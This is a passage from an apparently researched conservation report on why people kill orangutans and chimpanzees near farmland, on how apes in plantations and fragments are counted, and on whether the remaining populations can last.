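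The two estimates for the past year combine the same answers in different ways. Suppose that four of the ten people questioned in a village each say that someone killed one orangutan last year. Adding up the answers gives four, which is too many if they all mean the same animal. Averaging gives 0.4, which is too few if the other six had not heard about the killing. This problem alone makes one estimate more than twice the other, and the narrow intervals in the table are misleading because they do not account for it. The lifetime figure is higher, but this does not show that killing has declined, because the figure also covers years when orangutans may have been more numerous.

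### Crop conflict and other reasons for killing

Among people who had seen an orangutan near their village, 53 of the 231 who reported conflict over crops (23%) said they had killed one, compared with 107 of the 1,440 who reported none (7%). But two-thirds of those who said they had killed an orangutan reported no conflict, because far more people had no conflict to report.

The survey does not show that conflict caused the killings. If conflict were the cause, people who lost crops often should have killed more than people who lost them rarely, but the rates were almost the same, at 21% for weekly or monthly conflict and 24% for conflict once a year or less. Something else may lead to both conflict and killing. For example, people who spend a lot of time in the forest were more likely to have killed an orangutan, and they may also have gardens near the forest.

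People reported conflict over crops mostly in the lowlands but more killing in the forested uplands and near logging concessions, which suggests that much of the killing happened away from farmland. People who went into the forest mainly to log, hunt or mine were more likely to have killed apes than those who went to gather other forest products.

*It's Not Just Conflict That Motivates Killing of Orangutans* (Davis, Mengersen and colleagues, 2013) sorts the reasons people gave more carefully than the 2011 study did. It re-analyses the same interviews, from over 5,000 people in 476 of the villages, so it is not independent support for the 2011 findings, although people sometimes cite it that way. It also cannot confirm that the answers were truthful.

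| Reason for killing | Killings in the village (Meijaard and colleagues) | Respondent's own killings (Meijaard and colleagues) | Respondent's own killings (Davis and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 54% | 14% | 56% |
| Fear, self-defence or crop damage | 24% | 7% | 24% |
| Other reasons | 11% | 38% | 20% |
| Don't know | 11% | 41% | left out |

The 56% figure is 80 of 143 people, because Davis and colleagues counted only those who gave a usable reason and left out answers of "other" and "don't know". This doesn't fully explain the jump from 14%, since 80 people is about a third of the 232 who admitted killing, so the researchers must also have classified many answers differently. The most cautious reading is that at least a third of those who admitted killing an orangutan did so to eat it. Food was also the reason in 54% of answers about other people's killings, where respondents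 had less to hide, which makes the higher figure believable.

Twelve people said they had killed an orangutan because it ate or interfered with crops, and 22 said they had done so out of fear or in self-defence. But three who traded in animals or meat accounted for 66 of the 328 orangutans in the analysis, and five who wanted traditional medicine accounted for 24. These figures exclude a respondent who claimed to have killed 100 for medicine.

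Most people in the survey had never killed an orangutan. The earlier paper's figure of 95% is better than Davis and colleagues' 97%, which seems to include everyone outside the 143, even people who admitted killing one but gave no usable reason.

Davis and colleagues also estimated how many orangutans the people of Kalimantan had killed within the respondents' hunting lifetimes. The abstract and the results section both imply a total of about 56,000 but divide it differently. The abstract gives 12,690 to 29,024 killings for conflict reasons, while the results give 16,275 to 35,203. Estimates of killings for other reasons are higher in both, but in the results the two ranges overlap heavily. The conclusion that people kill orangutans for food more often than over crops is better supported than any regional total.

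### What people may not tell an interviewer

Self-reports of killing can be too low or too high. Orangutans are protected by law, and 73% of respondents knew it, so some who had killed one probably said they had not. Others may have falsely claimed a killing, since killing an orangutan can be a sign of skill in the forest. Neighbours agreed more often when they said there had been no killing than when they said there had been one, which could mean that some had not heard of a killing or that some people invented or concealed killings.

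The 41% who said they did not know why they had killed an orangutan may have been withholding their reasons. Few people would forget such a reason, and Meijaard and colleagues suspect that fear of the law made the answers vague. The same fear makes another result hard to interpret. Among people who had seen an orangutan near their village, 8% of those who knew that national law protected the species admitted killing one, compared with 19% of those who thought it did not. Knowing about the law may deter people from killing orangutans, or it may only make them less willing to admit it.

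The survey may have overestimated killings because of how it chose respondents. Davis and colleagues say that interviewers looked for villagers who knew about orangutans. Such people are more likely than their neighbours to have killed one, so applying their rates to all men in the region would exaggerate the total. Meijaard and colleagues adjusted for people who could not identify an orangutan, but that may not fully correct the bias. However, the survey sampled villages, so it may have undercounted killings by company workers. One researcher had told the team of high killing rates in several oil palm plantations.

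A forestry ministry spokesman called the findings "bombastic", and representatives of the Dayak, the indigenous peoples who made up two-thirds of the respondents, said that such killings hardly ever happened. Davis and colleagues reply that even a high total would be almost invisible locally, because it would mean about one orangutan killed per village every 1.3 to 5 years. They divided the killings among some 4,000 villages, but the earlier paper places only 1,717 in the orangutan's range. Dividing the past year's estimates by that number gives about one killing per village every one to two years, which is still rare enough that most people would never see one.

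Randomised response could reduce dishonesty in surveys. In one version, each person privately rolls a die to determine whether they answer truthfully or give a fixed answer, so no single "yes" incriminates anyone. Researchers can still work out the overall rate because they know the odds. Meijaard and colleagues recommended the method for later surveys. They had not run a follow-up survey to check their results, and their data are now more than 15 years old.

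### Why people tolerate apes

At Bossou, religion protects the chimpanzees. The founding family of this Manon village regards them as its totem, an animal that spiritually represents a group of relatives. The family believes its ancestors' souls rest on the hill of Gban, at the centre of the chimpanzees' range. The researchers interviewed five families of attack victims, and each had at least one member with this totem. All were angry, but two said they had not taken revenge because of the totem. Some villagers believe the Bossou chimpanzees cannot have carried out the attacks, and blame chimpanzees from elsewhere or people who turn into chimpanzees.

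Bossou also gets material benefits from its chimpanzees. Four of the five families said that preserving them mattered for research, and mentioned the primary school and health centre that research had brought. The interviewer was managing the research site at the time, so the families may have answered out of politeness. It is hard to tell how much tolerance would remain if the researchers left.

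Tolerance also does not protect apes from every threat. IUCN APES Portal's *Bossou* gives the last estimate as seven chimpanzees, down from at least 12 during the papaya study, and reports that the number is still falling. It names isolation, caused by the loss and break-up of forest, as a key threat, and people's tolerance cannot bring new females into an isolated group.

People at Bulindi don't revere chimpanzees as ancestors, though several said that killing one would bring bad luck or death. Seventy percent of those interviewed could name something good about chimpanzees, and three-quarters of these said that chimpanzees drive off baboons and monkeys. McLennan and Hill did not test whether they do, but the belief alone makes farmers more patient.

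*Apes and agriculture* reports that people around Kinabatangan are relaxed about orangutans. This may be because an orangutan that eats palm fruit on a company's estate is not eating a family's food. But oil palm does not produce tolerance by itself. In Kalimantan, people in villages with oil palm were more likely to report crop feeding, and the main reason for killing orangutans was to eat them.

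Mitani and colleagues argue that apes will survive alongside people only where their presence is a net benefit, and that jobs, healthcare and schooling should depend directly on conservation results. They cite Rwanda, where mountain gorilla tourism earns millions of dollars a year and only one gorilla died because of the fighting between 1990 and 1994. They think the two sides kept away from the gorillas because the winner would inherit the income. This approach is hard to copy on farmland. McLennan and Hill advise against bringing tourists to see chimpanzees near villages, because chimpanzees that lose their fear of people may take more crops and threaten residents.

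### How tolerance breaks down

At Dindefelo, a community reserve in south-eastern Senegal with 14 villages in and around it, people had long lived peacefully with chimpanzees. The Peulh, one of the main ethnic groups there, have a taboo against killing or eating them. *Savanna chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes) crop feeding at Dindefelo, Senegal* (Dotras, Barciela and colleagues, 2024) records seven direct observations of chimpanzees eating mangoes in and beside the village of Nandoumary between February and April 2021, and another 19 visits reported by villagers. Mangoes provide food and cash in the dry season, when farmers without irrigation have little else to sell. People nevertheless stayed calm, even when chimpanzees walked past their houses. Like the farmers at Bulindi, they thought the chimpanzees kept more destructive monkeys out of the trees.

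On 13 March 2023 a field assistant went to a mango orchard near Segou, another village in the reserve. Two 15-year-old boys had chased an adult male chimpanzee out of a mango tree and into the top of a fig tree, and were stoning it while six dogs barked. He told the boys that attacking chimpanzees was dangerous and illegal, sent them home, drove off the dogs and left so the chimpanzee could come down. Four days later a villager reported a dead chimpanzee under the same fig tree.

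The evidence is not strong enough to conclude that the boys or their dogs killed the chimpanzee. It was a young adult with bruises on its back and no obvious wounds on its head or limbs, and something had dragged the body about a metre. The team could not tell its sex, or whether it was the animal that the assistant had seen. Dotras and colleagues write that they could not determine the cause of death, nor "reasonably speculate" about it. They did establish that the boys harassed a crop-feeding chimpanzee despite the taboo. One incident cannot show that tolerance at Dindefelo is collapsing, but the team treats it as a warning and has since run awareness sessions in villages and schools.

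The change at Bulindi is better documented, and it followed the loss of forest. Residents told McLennan and Hill that chimpanzees had been entering gardens for two to ten years and behaving aggressively for less than five, which fits the start of heavy logging around 2000. By 2007 people often shouted at the animals, stoned them or chased them with dogs, and some farmers set traps, which they apparently would not have done before. After the second attack on a child, local men discussed whether to kill the chimpanzees. Most residents thought there were more chimpanzees than before, but the animals may only have become easier to see as the forest shrank.

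This probably becomes a vicious circle, in which clearing forest brings chimpanzees into villages, people harass them, and the harassed chimpanzees become more aggressive, which makes people readier to harm them. In April 2026, some residents of Mubende threatened to hunt the chimpanzees if the authorities did nothing. Newcomers can also weaken tolerance. At Bossou, refugees from the civil wars in Liberia and Côte d'Ivoire brought their own beliefs, and some were less patient with chimpanzees.

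### Guarding, compensation and relocation

Guarding is the oldest remedy, but its measured results are poor where chimpanzees strongly want the crop. A guard who slept in the maize field at Sebitoli did not stop the 14 visits that Krief and colleagues filmed, though without a comparable unguarded field it is unknown how many other visits the guard prevented. At Dindefelo, children with sticks guard the other crops closely, and farmers say that chimpanzees leave those crops alone. Dotras and colleagues think the guarding may be one reason, but the chimpanzees there may never have learned to eat those crops. Guarding also puts children where they are most at risk. In Uganda's historical record, the worst baboon attacks were on children guarding fields.

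Removing a tempting crop may work better than guarding it. Some people at Bossou cut down papaya trees near the forest edge. Hockings and colleagues report that this reduced chimpanzee visits to the area, but they give no figures. At Sebitoli, *Between forest and croplands* reports that the supply of wild fruit did not affect how likely chimpanzees were to feed on maize, so planting more wild fruit in the forest is less promising there.

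Compensation has been tried on a small scale at Bossou, where the Japanese and Guinean research institutes paid for medical treatment after seven of the 11 attacks, as a sign of goodwill and without accepting responsibility. No family killed a chimpanzee in revenge, but religious belief also restrained them, so this does not show that the payments prevented revenge. Everyone interviewed expected help, some because they had stopped farming the forest to protect the animals.

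State compensation in Uganda has a worse record. A wildlife officer said after the Masindi deaths that chimpanzee attacks on community land qualified for payment. Yet in Kitgum district, where elephants are the problem, residents told a parliamentary committee that about 4,300 people were still waiting for payment after officials had assessed their losses, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026), a September report. The wildlife authority apologised. Such slow payment is unlikely to make people more patient with apes, and the mother in Mubende could not afford her baby's medicine in the meantime.

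Relocation appeals to many people who live with apes. At Bulindi, 15 people wanted the authorities to move the chimpanzees to a government reserve, and others wanted them kept together in one forest. McLennan and Hill judged, without a trial, that relocation was unlikely to be feasible, because moving a whole community would be costly and difficult and suitable forest is hard to find. For orangutans, governments and conservation groups have set up rescue units to handle conflicts with farmers and plantations. Davis and colleagues wrote in 2013 that government policies had so far failed to make such conflicts less frequent, but they gave no separate results for the units. In the Kalimantan interviews, people reported more killing in the forested uplands than in the farmed lowlands, so an orangutan that a rescue team moves from a garden to a distant forest may not be any safer.

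## Counts of apes in plantations, farmland and cut forest

How much killing a population can survive depends on its size, but apes on altered land are hard to count. Researchers use nests, photographs or DNA from dung, and the results are not always comparable because some give the number of animals while others show only that apes use one place more than another.

### From nests to animals

Surveyors who walk a line through forest overlook some nests, and the farther a nest is from the line, the more likely they are to miss it. They therefore measure how far each nest is from the line and calculate an effective strip width, the distance at which the nests they missed closer in balance the nests they saw farther out. Then:

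nests per km² = nests counted ÷ (length of line × 2 × effective strip width)

The next step is to divide the result by the share of animals that build nests, the number of nests each builds per day and the number of days a nest lasts, as Hadi and colleagues did on Sumatra.

Seaman, Bernard and colleagues (2019), in *Densities of Bornean orang‐utans (Pongo pygmaeus morio) in heavily degraded forest*, surveyed part of Sabah, in Malaysian Borneo. They counted 23 nests along one 2-kilometre line through logged forest. The effective strip width was 15.5 metres on each side, which gives an effective search area of 0.062 km² and a density of about 371 nests per km². They assumed that 85% of orangutans build nests, that each of these builds one a day, and that a nest lasts 259 days. Each orangutan therefore accounts for about 220 standing nests on average (0.85 × 1 × 259), and 371 ÷ 220 gives 1.7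 orangutans per km².

The team had not measured how long nests last in its own area, so it borrowed the 259 days from Gunung Palung, a similar forest in western Borneo. Published values for Borneo run from 202 to 602 days. Here is the same line of 23 nests under each:

| Days a nest lasts | Standing nests per orangutan | Orangutans per km² |
|---|---|---|
| 202 | 172 | 2.2 |
| 259 | 220 | 1.7 |
| 602 | 512 | 0.7 |

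The number of nests each orangutan builds per day affects the estimate as much as how long the nests last. Using Hadi and colleagues' value for Sumatra, 1.8 nests per day, lowers the middle estimate from 1.7 to 0.9. When Seaman and colleagues varied both the decay time and the building rate, their estimates for the logged-forest lines ranged from 0.46 to 6.91 orangutans per km².

An error in nest decay time matters less when comparing two kinds of land, because it cancels out if nests last equally long in both. Seaman and colleagues therefore advise treating their density estimates as relative measures. To get a reliable total, surveyors have to mark fresh nests and revisit them until they fall apart, which can take well over a year.

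Drones may soon replace much of the walking that surveyors do. *Using Deep Learning to Automate Orangutan Nest Detections on Aerial Images* and *Bornean orangutan nest identification using computer vision and deep learning models* both describe software that finds nests in pictures. The software still counts nests rather than apes, so the time nests take to decay remains a problem.

### Orangutans in logged forest and oil palm

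Loggers had worked most of the Sabah study area several times since 1978. Between 2013 and 2016 they salvage-logged one part of it, taking all the remaining trees of commercial value before its conversion to oil palm. They left some patches of forest and strips along rivers. The nearby oil palm estates were 8 to 12 years old and also contained forest patches on hillsides and strips along rivers.

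Seaman and colleagues walked their lines between April and August 2017. The analysis used 594 nests:

| Where the lines ran | Lines | Nests | Orangutans per km² | Range between lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous logged forest | 12 | 273 | 2.32 | 1.3–4.5 |
| Forest remnants in the salvage-logged area | 10 | 269 | 2.35 | 1.2–3.0 |
| Forest remnants in oil palm estates | 6 | 52 | 0.82 | 0.1–1.4 |

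The last row describes forest remnants, not the planted palms around them. Orangutan density in the remnants was about 65% lower than in the logged forest. This estimate is the weakest of the three because it is based on 52 nests, and surveyors usually want at least 60 to 80 for a reliable density.

Differences in nest decay are unlikely to explain the gap. For the remnants in oil palm to hold as many orangutans as the logged forest, nests there would have to disappear in about 92 days, less than half the shortest time recorded in Borneo. Orangutans may also reuse nests more where good trees are few, so nest counts may underestimate their numbers. But applying the shortest decay time and highest reuse rate that Seaman and colleagues considered to the remnants alone raises the density there to only about 1.25, little more than half that of the logged forest.

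Seaman and colleagues found nests on every survey line in the oil palm estates, some of them 6 kilometres or more from the nearest large forest. They also saw three orangutans there, all adult females with dependent young. Animals so far from forest are probably residents. But females seldom move far from where they were born, and Seaman and colleagues acknowledge that these may be effectively stranded.

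The similar densities in logged and salvage-logged forest are also less reassuring than they look, because the salvage logging had ended only a year or so before the survey. Orangutans give birth so seldom that a drop in births or infant survival would take many years to show in a nest count.

The team also tested which features of a place were linked to orangutan density. It mapped the forest with data from a 2014 flight carrying lidar, a laser scanner that measures the height and layering of vegetation. Only land type and variation in canopy height were clearly linked to density. An increase of two standard deviations in canopy height variation went with 1.25 more orangutans per km² (95% interval 0.45 to 2.06). Average canopy height, the number of layers, the amount of forest nearby and the distance to a large forest had no clear effect.

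This was somewhat unexpected, because orangutans prefer to travel through a canopy of even height, and a study at Kinabatangan had suggested the opposite. Seaman and colleagues attribute the result to *Macaranga*, fast-growing trees that had filled the most damaged places. These trees form a uniform canopy, and orangutans seem to avoid nesting in them. An uneven canopy would then be a sign of older, more varied forest. If so, part of the result could reflect where orangutans nest, since an orangutan that feeds among *Macaranga* but nests elsewhere leaves no nest there to count. The map is also three years older than the nest survey, and logging continued for part of that time.

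### Why a loss of 95% fits with orangutans in oil palm

Wich and colleagues estimated in 2012 that turning a forest into an industrial plantation kills or displaces more than 95% of its orangutans. They inferred the figure from what biologists know about how orangutans respond to clearance, not from counts before and after. Females and their young rarely get out of a cleared area, while males may move into other forest and compete with the orangutans already there. They also drew on unpublished findings from Sabah that large areas of oil palm with no natural trees cannot sustain viable populations.

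The density of 0.82 orangutans per km² in oil palm landscapes, about a third of that in logged forest, can be consistent with the losses Wich and colleagues estimated. They considered the whole area that a company converts, whereas Seaman and colleagues measured density only in the remaining forest. Suppose that 100 km² of logged forest holds 232 orangutans, the density in Sabah, and that a company plants 90 km² and leaves 10 km² of forest. At 0.82 per km², the remaining forest would hold about eight orangutans, a loss of roughly 96%. The two estimates agree as long as the remaining forest covers no more than about 14% of the land. If the company left 30% standing, the loss would be nearer 89%.

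The calculation assumes that hardly any orangutans live entirely among the palms, which fits the field evidence. Seaman and colleagues cite work in which most nests and feeding signs in oil palm were within 50 metres of forest. *Citizen science-based biodiversity monitoring in oil palm plantations* reports that orangutans on an estate in West Kalimantan used the forest set-asides most. Their average occupancy, the share of survey blocks where they were present, was around 0.25 in the planted areas, against 0.8 for the white-breasted waterhen, a common marsh bird. Orangutan occupancy changed a lot over five years, and the researchers don't yet know whether the number of orangutans changed or the same animals went into the palms more often when food was short.

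The 95% figure is less well supported for timber plantations. Wich and colleagues applied it to all industrial plantations, but they acknowledged evidence from the acacia estates of East Kalimantan that planted trees may sustain some orangutans. The figure also does not show how many animals die, because it combines those that die with those that move away.

### Photographs of chimpanzees in Sierra Leone

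Nest counts suit forest, but *Factors influencing wild chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes verus) relative abundance* describes a 91 km² landscape in the Moyamba district of south-western Sierra Leone that is 73% farmland, 17% swamp and less than 1% forest. Most of the trees are half-wild oil palms. The research team divided part of the landscape into squares 1.25 kilometres wide and set a camera in each of 27 squares for about eight months of dry season.

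Over 4,763 camera-days, the cameras recorded chimpanzees 44 times, at 12 of the 27 locations, and people 65 times, at 16 locations. Four cameras near orchards photographed chimpanzees carrying fruit such as mangoes and pineapples. Chimpanzees were active mostly early and late in the day, while people were active mostly around midday.

These are not counts of animals, because 44 records could be 44 chimpanzees or a few that passed repeatedly. The researchers treat the rate of photographs as a measure of relative abundance, which is useful for comparing squares within the study but not for comparing it with other sites. The cameras at Caiquene–Cadique, in Guinea-Bissau, recorded chimpanzees at about twenty times the rate in Moyamba, but they stood on chimpanzee paths, and the researchers there counted a new event after half an hour instead of an hour. It's therefore unclear how much of the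 difference is due to the number of chimpanzees. The Moyamba team also chose squares where farmers had told them to expect chimpanzees, so the 44% of places with a record probably overstates how much of the district chimpanzees use.

The team concluded that chimpanzees avoided roads and stayed near swamps, which farmers leave uncultivated. The final model accounted for 43% of the variation between places, but 34 percentage points of that came from a term that lets neighbouring squares resemble each other. Roads added about three points and swamps about six. Both effects may well be real, but most of what determines where these chimpanzees go remains unexplained.

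Researchers can estimate animal density from camera-trap photographs if they also know how far the animals travel in a day or how far from the camera they appear. For *Estimating Abundance of Crop‐Foraging Primates in Anthropogenic Landscapes Using Camera Traps*, a South African team tried two such methods on baboons in farmland. They estimated 1 to 3 baboons per km², and one method gave lower figures than the other at both study sites.

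For most of Sierra Leone, the available chimpanzee densities are estimated from nest counts. IUCN's *Outamba-Kilimi National Park* lists a 2010 survey that estimated 1,020 chimpanzees in the park (interval 658 to 1,596), or 0.97 per km². For the Kilimi part alone, where chimpanzees are scarcer, the estimate was 70 (interval 22 to 246). Surveys are least precise where apes are few, as they often are on farmland.

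### Chimpanzees identified from dung in Uganda

Ape dung contains cells from the animal's gut, which carry its DNA. By comparing about a dozen variable stretches of DNA, a laboratory can tell whether two samples came from the same ape. Researchers can then use repeat samples to estimate how many apes they missed, a method called capture–recapture. Suppose one round of collecting identifies 100 chimpanzees, and a second round also identifies 100, of which 50 were found in the first. This suggests that the first round found about half the population, so there are about 200 chimpanzees.

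McCarthy, Lester and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic censusing identifies an unexpectedly sizeable population of an endangered large mammal*, used DNA from dung to census chimpanzees in the farmed landscape that includes Bulindi, between the Budongo and Bugoma forests in Uganda. A nationwide census had estimated that about 70 chimpanzees lived there, by extrapolating from small nest surveys. Between 2011 and 2013 the team collected 865 dung samples across 633 km², mostly in strips of forest along rivers. The 662 samples with usable DNA came from 182 different chimpanzees.

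So there were at least two and a half times as many chimpanzees as the census had estimated, even without counting animals the team missed. One statistical model estimated the total at 256 (95% interval 246 to 321). Another, which accounts for where the team found each sample and includes forest patches the team did not search, gave 319 (288 to 357). Chimpanzees breed too slowly for the population to have grown that fast, especially while farmers were clearing the forest, so the earlier figure was too low.

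Monitors had independently counted three of the communities, which allows a check on the first model. At Bulindi both methods gave 19. At Kasongoire the model gave 38 and the monitors 34. At Kasokwa the model gave 8, with an interval of 8 to 9, but the monitors knew of 15. The team had searched little of the ground there, so it kept finding the same few animals and mistook them for the whole community. The interval does not account for that kind of error. Collectors also tend to miss infants' dung, which lowers the totals.

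The method is laborious. For *Non-Invasive Genetic Monitoring of Wild Central Chimpanzees* (2011), Arandjelovic, Head and colleagues collected 444 samples over four years in Loango National Park, Gabon. Only 46% had enough DNA, but the researchers still identified 121 chimpanzees in 132 km².

The Ugandan samples fell into at least nine groups, most of them with distinct male lineages, as expected if males still stay in the community where they were born. The landscape therefore seems to hold a chain of ordinary chimpanzee communities. McCarthy and colleagues think the chimpanzees are unlikely to last there if people keep clearing the forest.

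### Crowding

McCarthy and colleagues give two densities for the same chimpanzees, 0.40 per km² over the whole landscape and 2.13 per km² counting only the area of the forest fragments. The second is higher than the 1.3 per km² in the Budongo forest and about equal to the 2 per km² in Bugoma, but it does not by itself show that the fragments are as good for chimpanzees as intact forest, or better.

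One reason for doubt is that these chimpanzees also feed outside the forest fragments, in gardens and on fallow land, so dividing their number by the area of forest makes the forest look richer than it is. Another possible reason is crowding, in which apes that have lost their own forest move into what remains and temporarily raise the density there.

Suppose two forest blocks of 100 km² each hold 200 orangutans, and loggers clear one of them. Half of its orangutans die and the other half move into the second block, which now holds 300. A survey of only the second block soon after the clearance would find a 50% increase, although the total has fallen by a quarter. If that block can feed only 200, hunger, fights and fewer births will bring its numbers back down over the following years, and half the original population will be gone.

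Nest counts are especially prone to this because surveys count nests built over the previous eight months or more. When a block is cleared, its nests disappear with the trees.

The evidence for crowding is suggestive at best. Earlier surveys found higher orangutan densities around recently logged forest, as crowding would produce, but Seaman and colleagues did not find this in Sabah. They expect crowding there when the salvage-logged land becomes oil palm, because the neighbouring forests already hold many orangutans and one of them will be cut off unless someone keeps a corridor open. In Uganda, McCarthy and colleagues mention crowding as a possibility alongside the simpler explanation that chimpanzees gather where the food is. They also warn that the densities for Budongo and Bugoma come from other methods. A single survey can't separate the two explanations, but repeated counts over a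 decade could, since density should fall again if crowding raised it and hold steady if the habitat is good.

### Losses in forest that still stands

The counts so far each cover a single landscape. Voigt and colleagues (2018) combined survey data with land-use maps and estimated that Borneo as a whole lost more than 100,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015. *Changes to Sabah's orangutan population in recent times* cites this figure and names habitat loss, fragmentation and hunting as the main causes.

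Voigt and colleagues found that orangutan numbers fell fastest where people cleared the forest, but that this land accounted for only a small part of the total loss. Far more orangutans were lost from selectively logged or untouched forest, because most of them lived there to begin with. The most likely explanation for the losses in standing forest is killing. *Declining Orangutan Encounter Rates from Wallace to the Present* argues that, in earlier centuries, hunting also reduced orangutan numbers in Borneo's swamp forests once people began to exploit the swamps commercially. It also cites genetic evidence that Sabah's population fell at least tenfold, most likely within the last one or two hundred years.

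At the rates that villagers in Kalimantan reported to interviewers, people would have killed about 13,000 to 41,000 orangutans in 16 years, fewer than the modelled loss. Kalimantan has 83% of the range that Wich and colleagues mapped, so leaving out Malaysian Borneo explains little of the gap. Killing females also prevents later births, which would explain some of it. For the rest, either people kill more orangutans than they admit, something else is also reducing numbers in standing forest, or the modelled loss is too large. Seaman and colleagues cite a smaller decline, 25% over ten years, from *First integrative trend analysis for a great ape species in Borneo*. That analysis also found that survival was lowest in fragmented forest and near land that people had recently converted to farming.

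Wich and colleagues' map shows how much of the range lay in forest open to logging or clearance around 2010:

| Land use | Share of the orangutan's range on Borneo |
|---|---|
| Logging concessions in natural forest | 29% |
| Protected areas | 22% |
| Oil palm concessions, mostly not yet planted | 19% |
| Timber plantation concessions, mostly not yet planted | 6% |
| Other unprotected land | 24% |

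This map shows that 78% of the area where Borneo's orangutans live is outside protected areas. It doesn't measure how many animals live in each square kilometre, so it doesn't show that 78% of the orangutans live outside protected areas, though people often cite it for that, as Seaman and colleagues do. Logged forest can hold many orangutans. *Recent Surveys in the Forests of Ulu Segama Malua, Sabah, Malaysia* reports about 4,500 in one group of commercial forest reserves in 2002, and Seaman and colleagues describe the population in the part called Ulu Segama as roughly stable since then.

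Western chimpanzees seem to have declined in a similar way. According to *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region*, their numbers fell by 80% between 1990 and 2014, while their range shrank by only 20%. If both figures are right, their average density on the land they still occupied fell by about three-quarters, and a map of their range would not have shown most of the decline.

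The current total of 52,800 western chimpanzees is higher than earlier estimates, but this does not mean that they are recovering. The Wildlife Conservation Society's *Sweeping Census Provides New Population Estimate For Western Chimpanzees* reports that the new total combines 58 sets of survey data, three-quarters of them previously unpublished, from almost 11,000 kilometres of walking between 2001 and 2016. Western chimpanzees supply much of the evidence on farmland apes, but just over three-quarters of them live in a mixture of savanna and forest, according to Mongabay's *Western chimp numbers revised up to 53000 but development threats loom* (2019). The rest live in dense rainforest or, more rarely, on cropland.

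More recent publications still rely on these totals, which can be very imprecise for single countries. *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time* gives 1,908 chimpanzees for Guinea-Bissau, with an interval from 923 to 6,121, and reports that as many as 35% may live outside the parks. With an interval that wide, the population could halve without anyone being able to prove it.

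### Roads, people and wealth across Africa

Ordaz-Németh and colleagues (2021) compared survey estimates of ape density across Africa with conditions at each site. They found the lowest densities where gross domestic product (GDP) was high and where human impact on the land was greatest, measured by an index that includes population, roads and farmland.

*Apes and agriculture* reports that ape densities fall once a country's GDP exceeds about $5 billion a year, partly because of poaching. The review gives this as $500 to $2,500 per person. The range is wide because the threshold is for the whole economy. Five billion dollars is $2,500 each in a country of two million people and $500 each in a country of ten million. An economy may be large because people are richer or because there are more of them, and either could be bad for apes. The same review concludes that income is a poor predictor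 of whether apes survive.

The evidence on roads is more direct, but it differs between species. *Monitoring Great Ape and Elephant Abundance at Large Spatial Scales*, a survey in and around a national park in the Congo, found that chimpanzee density rose with distance from open roads for the first 15 to 20 kilometres. Gorillas showed little response to roads, and their density increased with distance outside the park, up to about 100 kilometres. One study found that distance from roads was the best predictor of bonobo nests, and attributed this to hunting near roads rather than to bonobos avoiding them.

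At a finer scale, chimpanzees are sometimes more common near roads. Large surveys in Sierra Leone and Gabon found fewer of them near major roads but more near minor ones, and at Caiquene–Cadique they used land beside gravel tracks more than land farther away. A road's effect on apes probably depends on who uses it. A track that carries villagers on bicycles may do them little harm, but a road that brings in hunters and carries meat to a city can empty the forest of apes for miles on either side.

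## Whether the remaining groups can last

Researchers use population models, which are computer simulations of births, deaths and movements, to estimate whether the apes in a place will still be there in a century. A count can't show this because it covers only one point in time. Researchers also compare the DNA of different groups, which can show whether apes born in one group breed in another.

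A typical orangutan model follows a set of simulated animals year by year. Each animal has a chance of dying that depends on its age, and each adult female has a chance of giving birth. Because these events are random, results vary between runs, so the modellers repeat the simulation many times. If the population dies out within 100 years in five runs out of 100, they put its risk of extinction over that period at 5%.

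In May 2016, 84 specialists met in Indonesia to assess whether the orangutans of Borneo and Sumatra could survive in the long term. CPSG, the IUCN's conservation planning group, ran the modelling, and its *Orangutan Population and Habitat Viability Assessment* calls a population viable if its chance of dying out is below 1% in 100 years and below 10% in 500 years. By that standard, the smallest viable population is 100 orangutans on Borneo and 150 on Sumatra, provided that people neither kill them nor clear their forest. Populations that small still shrink slowly and lose genetic variety. A population needs at least 500 orangutans to keep its numbers steady.

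### A worked decline

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that a forest holds 200 orangutans, and that births exceed natural deaths by 1% a year. If people kill 2% of the orangutans each year, the population changes like this:

next year's number = this year's number × (1 + 0.01 − 0.02)

If they kill four animals a year however many are left, it changes like this:

next year's number = this year's number × 1.01 − 4

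| Year | Nobody kills | People kill 2% a year | People kill four a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 20 | 244 | 164 | 156 |
| 40 | 298 | 134 | 102 |
| 60 | 363 | 109 | 37 |
| 70 | 401 | 99 | 0 |

In a population of 200 orangutans, killing 2% a year and killing four a year have much the same effect for the first 20 years. If people keep killing 2%, they kill fewer animals as numbers fall, and the population halves in about 69 years. If they keep killing four, the share killed rises from 2% to 11% by year 60, and the last orangutan dies in about year 70. At 1% growth, only a population of 400 or more could replace four animals a year.

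A fixed percentage reasonably describes losses to hunters who kill the orangutans they happen to meet, since they meet fewer as numbers fall. A fixed number fits better where demand determines how many are taken. If traders want a certain number of infants each year as pets, for example, hunters may search harder as orangutans become scarce. *Disease Risk and Conservation Implications of Orangutan Translocations* notes that capturing an infant nearly always means killing its mother, so this trade also removes breeding females.

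Surveyors would have trouble detecting the decline in time. After 20 years the population is down by about a fifth. *Changes to Sabah's orangutan population in recent times* estimated 9,558 orangutans from an aerial nest survey, with an interval from 6,815 to 15,129, or 29% below the estimate to 58% above it. Two surveys that imprecise could easily miss the loss of a fifth.

### Extinction debt

The population in the example can still recover. If people killed four orangutans a year and stopped in year 40, the remaining 102 would grow back to 200 in a little under 70 years. Extinction debt is worse because past change has already made the losses certain, even if nobody does any further harm.

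Suppose a company clears most of a forest, and the remaining fragment can keep adult orangutans alive but is too poor for them to raise young. Twenty females aged 13 to 20 live there. In recent orangutan models, a female aged 13 to 41 has a 99.3% chance of surviving each year, so about 17 of the 20 would still be alive twenty years after the clearing. Visitors would see healthy adults feeding and nesting, and could truthfully report that orangutans had lived among the palms for two decades. But no female in these models lives past 55, so the last would be dead about 42 years after the clearing.

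A group's survival for decades is weak evidence that it can last. Better evidence would be that females born in its fragment have raised daughters there. Since a female first gives birth at about 15, observing this takes at least 30 years.

Forecasts can also mislead if they stop too soon. CPSG estimated that the 1,270 orangutans of Trumon-Singkil, on Sumatra, had practically no risk of extinction within 100 years but were certain to die out within 500. For the 5,920 in West Leuser, the risks were 0.8% within 100 years and 100% within 500. These forecasts include the clearing and killing that workshop participants expected to continue, so they are not extinction debts. In runs where the clearing and killing stopped immediately, the outlook for both populations was good. In the same exercise, CPSG estimated that the 4,020 orangutans of Katingan, on Borneo, had no risk of extinction within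 a century, but that only 472 to 663 of them would be left by then.

### How much killing a population can bear

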